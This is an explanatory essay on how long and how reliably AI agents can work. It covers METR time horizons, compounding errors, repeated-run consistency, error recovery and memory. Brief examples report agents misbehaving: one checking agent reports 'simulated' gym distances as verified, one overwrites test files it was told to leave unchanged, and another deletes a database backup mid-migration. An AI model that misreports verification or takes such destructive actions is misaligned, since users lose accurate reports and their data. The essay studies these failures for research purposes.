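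A much higher estimate for 80% success is also in circulation, at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. METR did not measure it, and METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), explains that the estimate comes from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours. That index combines many benchmarks into one number with no natural unit, so the conversion assumes that an old relationship between the two scales still holds for much stronger models.

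The fivefold ratio gives a rough estimate of how far reliable performance lags behind occasional performance. Horizons have to double about 2.3 times to grow fivefold. When they doubled every seven months, models took about 16 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them four times out of five. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes a little over eight months. Getting to 99% takes much longer. On GPT-5's curve, the 50% horizon is about 280 times the 99% horizon. That is roughly eight doublings, or almost two and a half years even at the faster pace. This estimate assumes the curve keeps its shape, and nobody has good measurements at 99% to check it against.

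Believers can cite the eight-month lag in their favor. Doubters can reasonably reply that a worker who fails one job in five still needs close supervision, and that this lag isn't the one between reasoning and acting. A horizon scores the whole job, so when an agent fails a two-hour task, the score doesn't show whether the agent never understood the problem or understood it and then edited the wrong file.

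Scores on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, were an exception to the speed-up that Epoch AI found. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on work without tools. If so, models improved fastest at what developers trained them to do, which supports the believers' premise about training more than the idea that one general ability raises everything at once. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to be sure of detecting a change.

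### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. This is a fair approximation for METR's tasks as a whole. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried the same approach on questions about videos, human time was a poor guide to whether models succeeded.

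Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked the straight-line assumption on METR's own software tasks. They replaced the line with a curve that could bend anywhere to fit the data, and used the same curve for all 26 models. To guard against overfitting, they split the groups of related tasks into five parts and tested the curve's predictions on each part after fitting it to the other four. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

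The line was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these models the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

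GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies inside the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. GPT-5's chances of success on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks may also be closer together than the 94% and 80% in the worked example. The factor of five between the two horizons could partly reflect where those models happened to be on the line.

The criticism barely affects the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, their results were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's chart may be a good record of how fast ability has grown even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. But they warn that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than the present ones. It could flatten again, which would make horizons rise sharply with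 little real improvement, or it could steepen.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as exact, but it usually has only about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it has too few valid attempts and uses an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in November with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider.

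The horizons themselves are less certain. People vary a good deal in how long they take on the same task. If METR's contractors were consistently fast or slow by about that much, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could really be a little over two hours or more than eleven. METR also averages only the successful attempts. If two engineers finish a task in two hours and two others give up, it counts as a two-hour task, although it is harder than one that all four could finish in that time. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR thinks its contractors' unfamiliarity with the projects makes the times too long, but the bonus for speed makes them shorter.

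Most of this doesn't affect the doubling time, because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double and the rate of growth would be the same. The error would not cancel if the factor grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gives its harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, though the public data can't test this. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons have grown.

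The times for long tasks are the least certain. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the pace METR reported in November, the best public model's 50% horizon would pass 32 hours in about a month.

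## Whether long tasks fail because small errors add up

Time horizons measure how often agents complete tasks of a given length, but they don't show why agents fail at longer ones. The simplest explanation is that small errors add up. Longer tasks have more steps, and an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step will probably make at least one over a thousand steps.

### The arithmetic of many steps

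If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it completes with probability s is H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

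If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its error rate e = 1 − p is small, then ln(p) is almost exactly −e. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/e steps, and halving the error rate doubles that length.

Doubters and believers both use this formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) takes its assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.) The paper reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete at the same success rate, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. That length can keep doubling as long as developers keep halving the error rate,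 even while scores on short tests hardly move.

The researchers gave models a table that assigned a number to each of many common words, then a list of words whose numbers the model had to add up in one reply. GPT-5 could add lists of up to 2,176 words correctly at least 80% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add lists of up to 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000, so both models would get nearly full marks on a test of single steps.

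### A half-life for agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord measured their length by the minutes a person would need. In this constant-hazard model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, so its 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

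Under this model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times as long, or about 1/3.1 of its length, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Adding a nine at a fixed task length, a step in what Karpathy calls the march of nines, therefore requires horizons to grow tenfold. That takes about two years if they double every seven months and about one year if they double every 3.6 months.

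However, the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts a ratio of 3.1. Ord's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give a ratio of four, and he thought this was close enough to 3.1 given the noise. The people METR paid to do the tasks fitted the constant-hazard model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

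In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the risk of failure stays constant during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the time scale and k determines how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37.

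The curves give similar horizons near a 50% success rate but very different ones at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. A curve as steep as METR's for GPT-5 gives about six minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives under 90 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, though Ord finds the Weibull more plausible and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

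k may also be below 1 because some tasks are harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success at two hours is about 47%. If every task had the same constant risk, success at four hours would be the square of that, or 22%. It is actually 38%, because most of the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the risk appears to fall over time even though it is constant within each task.

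Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's kind can come from such a mixture if its 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon. A ratio of five meets that condition. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the risk falls, or from tasks in which it rises, so horizon data alone can't settle the question.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

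Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Researchers report them with two scores. Pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all k. The two can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose agent A always completes 80% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while agent B has an independent 90% chance of success on each try at any task. With three tries, A scores 80% on both measures, while B scores 99.9% on pass@3 and about 73% on pass^3.

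| Agent | One try | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

A programmer who can test four drafts and keep one that works should choose B, while a company that runs the same jobs every night may do better with A.

Current agents are a mixture of the two. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails on another third, so its results there look much like A's. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single try and 25% in all eight tries. If it had had an independent 61% chance on every try at every task, it would have completed only 2% in all eight.

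The newest repeated-run results come from Google DeepMind, though they cover single questions instead of agent tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Sol got at least one of four answers right more often than GPT-6.2 Astra (98.4% to 97.9%), but got all four right less often (95.8% to 97.5%). The differences are small enough to be chance, but this is the same reversal as in the worked case.

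The questions came in groups of four close variants, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered each question four times. It was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get the same question right four times in a row 84% of the time, but it did so 93.8% of the time, so its errors tended to recur on the same questions. Failing one variant hardly predicted failing another, though. If failures were independent across variants, the model would get all 16 answers in a group right 77.4% of the time, and it did so 80.5% of the time.

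A long task consists of many different steps, so it is more like working through the variants than repeating one question. This supports pⁿ as a starting estimate. More reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 5.5 more consistent, as believers would expect. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised its score for getting all 16 answers right from 35.3% to 67.6%, while its chance of getting at least one right stayed close to 100%. The extra effort helped much less on questions about images.

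Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. An agent that completes a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)² on it, which is 0 at 50% and 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. They found that large gains in accuracy over two years of model releases brought only small gains in their overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. This is compatible with METR's finding that 80% horizons rise about as fast as 50% horizons, because an agent can improve without becoming more consistent. If it used to fail the same 40% of tasks every time and now fails the same 10% every time, it is far more useful, but its consistency score hasn't changed.

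Repeated runs also test whether the risk is constant within a task. If it is, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as likely as completing a four-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter as long as the ordinary one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who calculated from METR's data that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3. Making a task 2.3 times as long therefore lowered the chance of success as much as requiring four successes in a row. So if we allow for some tasks being harder than others, extra length seems to lower the chance of success more than a constant risk predicts. Ord concluded the opposite from the averages.

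### When a longer task makes the same steps harder

That extra damage could occur because the risk rises as an agent works through a task, or because long tasks are harder from the beginning. METR's data can't separate these explanations because each of its tasks has only one length, so Zhao built tasks with two lengths. The model works through a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. A 24-step problem is exactly the first half of a 48-step problem.

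The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. The drop appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When the lists were held fixed, asking Qwen3-8B for more steps made little difference.

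These are small models doing artificial sums. But a real long task also tends to involve more material, such as a larger codebase. If the effect carries over to real work, error rates measured on short tasks will make long ones look easier than they are.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula pⁿ also assumes that a mistake has no effect on later steps. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a version of their adding task that ran over many turns. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number in the table and added that number to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

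When models had to answer immediately, all but the smallest ones got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To test whether a model's earlier errors lead to later ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, so the length of the conversation wasn't causing their errors. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of text full of mistakes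 is another mistake.

Larger models were just as susceptible to the effect of earlier errors, but reasoning models were less so. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in non-reasoning models.

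This is some of the best evidence for the belief that autonomy follows from reasoning. A failure that looked like a defect in acting disappeared when models learned to reason, without a separate remedy. The adding task is a favourable case, though, because an agent can't always ignore what it did earlier. If it has chosen the wrong database for a project, thinking afresh about the next query won't help. Zhao's models could also reason, but longer problems still made their early steps worse.

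*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) shows that a good fit to pⁿ can mislead. Mittal tested nine mostly older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. The formula fitted better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Giving the models a shortened history made success rates fall faster as tasks got longer, so shortening the history isn't a general fix.

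Some long runs fail because of a single bad decision. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark the earliest mistake that led to each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way through. That figure is partly an artefact, because a run can continue long after it has gone wrong, which makes the mistake look early. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

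*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on them. On the evidence so far, pⁿ is a reasonable first estimate of that reliability but not a general theory of it.

### Ten open models on short and long tasks

*Beyond pass@1* is the largest of these studies to vary the length of realistic agent tasks and repeat every run. Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, yielding 23,392 completed runs.

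With the plain scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% in the next two length groups, and was 52.1% on the longest. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This fits the idea that an agent's chance of failing depends on how many steps it takes, rather than on how long the task would take a person.

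Some models changed places between short tasks and long ones:

| Model | Success on the shortest tasks | Success on the longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% (1st) | 66.7% (4th) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% (joint 2nd) | 82.8% (1st) |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% (5th) | 51.5% (7th) |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% (6th) | 34.3% (8th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% (7th) | 54.5% (6th) |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% (8th) | 55.6% (5th) |

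Both columns in Khanal and colleagues' table measure success on a single try, so the table compares short tasks with long ones, not capability with reliability as they conclude. The same four models led both lists, and the margins of error are 4 to 10 points. The clearest change between the lists is Qwen3 30B, which matched Llama 3.3 70B on short tasks but trailed it by 20 points on long ones.

The paper also reports that success fell faster than pⁿ predicts, but eight of its ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have fallen to 74% and scored 84.8%. The paper's main example is Qwen3 30B, which scored 75.8% on short tasks. That predicts 33% on tasks four times as long, but the model scored 22.2% in the third group. The stronger evidence for linked errors is that runs on long tasks more often failed before finishing the first part of the job. For GLM-4.5 Air,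 the share of such failures rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. That resembles Zhao's result, although the opening parts of long tasks may also have been harder.

Two other findings need similar care. The strongest models' results varied more from task to task on long work than on short work, mainly because they almost never failed short tasks. They also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs on the longest tasks. The paper's test for a meltdown is a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses. With the paper's settings, four different tools in five calls can be enough, and a competent agent might do that on purpose.

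The second scaffold let agents write notes to themselves and added those notes to every later prompt. It didn't clearly help any model on the two longest groups of tasks. Six models did worse and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing and rereading notes used up a limited allowance of steps and text. Each run was also a single session with its history still available, so the agents needed notes less than an agent that works for days.

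All ten models were open, and the researchers turned reasoning off in the two Qwen models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

Khanal and colleagues recommend cutting long tasks into short ones and starting the agent afresh for each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. But every piece has to succeed, and four pieces at 92.9% each give 74%, which is worse than leaving the task whole. Nearly all of the benefit depends on detecting which pieces have failed. If something checks each piece and allows one independent retry, each piece succeeds 99.5% of the time and all four succeed 98% of the time.

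## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

An agent can make several mistakes on a long task and still finish it if it repairs them. Believers expect this ability to come with reasoning, because working out what went wrong is a reasoning problem. If they are right, models that reason better should recover more often. Doubters think recovery is a separate skill, so they expect models to keep failing once something breaks, even on jobs they can do when all goes well. Counting failed tasks can't settle this, because an agent that fails may never have been able to do the task.

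### One mistake, from detection to repair

To recover from an error, an agent must detect it, find its source, undo its effects and resume the task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini failed to undo the effects of its error. The agent had to repair a software library that reads astronomical images, then produce a catalogue of a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken to test whether the library rejected them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones.

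This error is easy to miss because the program did not crash. The visible symptom is that the library now accepts six files it should reject. An agent that notices this might well blame its own repair of the library instead of the mode setting that caused the problem. Undoing the damage is even harder, because overwriting a file destroys its old contents unless a copy exists. The agent made six new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. To resume properly, the agent would have had to restore the originals and rerun the catalogue program in the right mode. The run ended with nine of ten requirements met.

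### Noticing that something is wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each model was tested with three scaffolds. In the failed runs, the error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5's command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message. GPT-5 assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. No error appeared until step 23, when it tried to add the site to the project's version history.

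Even among successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent recovered from. If we count every failed run as containing an error, about 27% of the runs with errors ended in success. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, based on 2,518 runs in software, terminal work and science. After a first serious mistake, agents still completed the task 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake.

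Agents often fail to use the warnings they get. In Zhao and colleagues' data, visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This contrast is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted responses in failed runs only until the run could no longer recover, which gave those agents less time to respond.

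Wang and colleagues found much the same in 95 failed runs. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One checking agent said that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often agents do use such evidence.

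Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback such as error messages steered them back. Agents doing terminal work more often noticed a mistake but failed to recover. Scaffolds can make feedback more useful, but only when a mistake produces some. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models and changed where error messages appeared in the conversation. Putting the error in a new user message, while keeping the failed exchange in the conversation, raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. This placement was not the best for every model, and it brought no measurable gain on a test that also included silent data corruption.

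### Finding the source

An agent that detects that something is wrong can still spend the rest of its run on the wrong repair. This happened in 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, and these agents typically continued for another 21 steps after the run could no longer succeed. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents that detected a loop often made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop returned in another form.

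Rahman and colleagues tested this ability separately by giving six models the records of other agents' runs and asking them to find the first mistake. Even the best answers matched the human annotators on only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so weak or old models can't explain the result. The models had to name the exact step, which an agent often doesn't need to do to repair a mistake. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the ability to recover from mistakes doesn't simply come with reasoning.

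The same researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on runs that people had labelled. It located mistakes better than all six, even on scientific tasks, which were absent from its training data. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This suggests that general reasoning doesn't give a model the skill of finding mistakes, but a known kind of training can. The result weakens the speed claim, though it supports the claim that little further invention is needed.

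### Undoing the damage

Zhuang and colleagues built software that saves an agent's files and conversation history before each of its decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can pick an earlier point to return to. The software restores the files and history from that point, then adds a note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt. In the astronomy task, the agent went back to just before it made the catalogue. It kept the repaired library, got the six original files back, chose the right mode and met all ten requirements.

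On 82 long engineering tasks, letting GPT-5.4 rewind its work raised its success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the history but not the files resulted in a success rate of only 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. Another test started from identical copies of 50 runs that had each failed the same requirement five times in a row. Agents that could only continue rescued 8% of these runs, and agents that could rewind rescued 30%. The model was the same in both cases, so being unable to rewind had caused some of the failures, though most of the stuck runs failed even with rewinding.

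The 82 tasks suited the method because they involved many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and because after each submission the agent learned which requirement it had failed first, which helped it detect its mistakes. On the standard Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Rewinding also restores only files in the agent's working folder, so if the agent had emailed the faulty catalogue to an observatory, rewinding would not have recalled the email.

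*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery from actions that affect outside systems. Suppose an agent tries to renew a subscription and the payment company charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the charge went through. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the subscription may lapse.

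The study ran each job twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation, and measured recovery only on jobs the agent could do when nothing went wrong. In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs. When the confirmation was lost on a job they could do, they recovered 46.7% of the time. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of normal runs. With a scaffold that simply retried failed calls, they recovered only 21% of the time.

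The test shows little about what the models would have decided for themselves, because the retry rule was part of the scaffold. Competent models failed to recover and newer ones did no better than small ones, which seems to fit what doubters predict. But the same rule worked 78% of the time when the connection failed before anything had changed. When the researchers made every server recognise and ignore repeated requests, a kind of protection banks and online shops already use, the commercial models' recovery rate rose to 97%. The results come from only 12 kinds of job, so the comparison between models is very uncertain.

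### Resuming without a history

Khanal and colleagues recommended cutting long tasks into short ones and starting the agent afresh for each. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* that this can leave mistakes uncorrected. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places, and gave the models a winning strategy. In one version, a model made every move in a separate call and saw only the current board. Earlier mistakes could no longer lead to new ones through the conversation history, but if one call returned a wrong board, the next continued from it as if it were correct. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

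Taking a majority vote over several attempts at each move helped little on the hardest moves, because o4-mini got some of them wrong more than half the time. With or without voting, it never solved the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé then had it predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With these changes, it solved the puzzle 76% of the time.

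The experiment's design caused the bottleneck, so the result doesn't show that agents can't recover. The models had no tools, and many of their errors were miscounts in long rows of identical pieces, which a short program would avoid. The result does show a trade-off, because a history full of errors can cause more errors, but an agent needs that history to find its mistakes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) also found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that looked ahead often did.

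### Whether better models recover more often

Kwa and colleagues credited part of the growth in time horizons to better adaptation to mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Across 1,259 runs on office, desktop and web tasks, agents repaired 52% of the 1,403 errors examined without help, usually within two or three steps. On tasks where all three models compared had made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. Some of this improvement may come from newer models making milder errors.

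Better models also seem to respond to their errors differently. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compared nine models on business software and found that the stronger ones were more likely to look for new information after an error, while weaker ones tended to repeat themselves. Giving the agents documentation raised recovery from wrong inputs and from faulty reasoning by about 21 points each, so some agents had failed to recover because they hadn't obtained the information they needed.

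Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their test, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in a controlled way by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held up on slightly longer tasks, then dropped sharply as tasks grew longer still, soonest on websites. An AI judge, checked against a person's labels on 40 runs, attributed many failures to bad plans for parts of the task and to lost or neglected information. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so it could not recover when the move failed.

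They infer that larger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, but HORIZON didn't test that. Its performance curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two 2025 models that were not the strongest in their families, and it measured where agents fail, not how often they recover. The improvement that Duan and colleagues measured between two Claude models is more direct evidence, and it counts against that inference.

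The studies report very different recovery rates, mainly because they count different things:

| Study | Models | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 | The agent repairs one particular error | 52% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A mix, including Claude, GPT and Qwen models | The agent completes the task after a serious mistake | 30.5% |
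| Zhuang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | The agent completes a task on which it was stuck | 8%, or 30% with rewinding |
| Sah and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2 | The job takes effect exactly once after a lost confirmation | 21%, or 97% if servers ignore repeats |

Repairing only some errors is often not enough to complete a task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that repaired all their errors completed 60% of tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18%, slightly fewer than those that repaired none. A modest rise in the chance of repairing each error could therefore greatly increase the completion rate on tasks where agents make several errors.

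### What training rewards

Agents may be worse at repairing mistakes than at reasoning because they get little practice at repair. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 training runs and repairs it in five of those 100. If the other 900 runs succeed, reinforcement learning that scores only the final result will reward 900 runs with no serious mistake and five with a repair. The agent mostly learns to avoid mistakes, and as it improves, it gets even fewer chances to practise repairing them.

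Learning from demonstrations has a similar weakness. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) explains that an expert makes few mistakes, so a weaker model that copies the expert can end up in situations the demonstrations never covered. One remedy is to demonstrate repairs. *ReTerm* (2026) restored the states in which a weaker agent had failed, had a stronger model continue from there, and kept about 10,000 of the successful repairs as training examples.

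If lack of practice is the cause, training on repairs should help, and in small models it does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, took failed runs, added a diagnosis of the error and had the model try again several times from that point. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. *PivotOPD* (2026) compared training on repairs with training only to prevent mistakes. On 72 replayed mistakes from simulated household tasks, the model trained on repairs had a 26.9% higher recovery rate. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports gains in both recovery and task completion for a small robot-control model, including on real-world tasks.

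Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks can still improve recovery, however. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a model 191 records that ended in a failed tool call and checked whether its next action corrected the call. It did so 27.2% of the time before the training and 41.4% afterwards. Believers can therefore expect some improvement in recovery from the training that developers already do, and more if developers add practice at repairs. That practice is easiest to provide where a computer can restore the broken state and check the result, as with files and code. It is much harder for a mistake in a negotiation, where nobody can put the other side back in their earlier position.

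## Whether agents keep to a goal for days and learn on the way

An agent can repair a mistake only if it still has the right goal and remembers what it has tried. For a few hours, the goal and the record of its attempts usually fit in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. Over days the context fills up, and the scaffold has to shorten it.

### What survives a summary

Training fixes a model's general knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Zhang and colleagues describe this knowledge as "static after training" and hard to update precisely. An agent placing its thousandth order therefore normally uses the same weights as for its first. Anything it has learned on the job is in the context, or in files the scaffold lets it read and write.

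An agent usually keeps its original instructions, because the scaffold repeats them at the top of every prompt, but it is more likely to lose what it learns later. Suppose an agent that runs a shop discovers on day 12 that a supplier sends half-empty boxes unless the order states a quantity per box. If the next summary records only that the supplier is cheap, the agent will probably leave out the quantity again.

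If each summary keeps a detail 99% of the time, the detail has a 90% chance of surviving ten summaries but only a 13% chance of surviving 200. An agent that works for days needs to store important facts where the summaries can't remove them, and to guess which facts will turn out to be important.

A longer context means fewer summaries, but it isn't the same as memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can take in a huge amount of text and still start every session with nothing from the last one.

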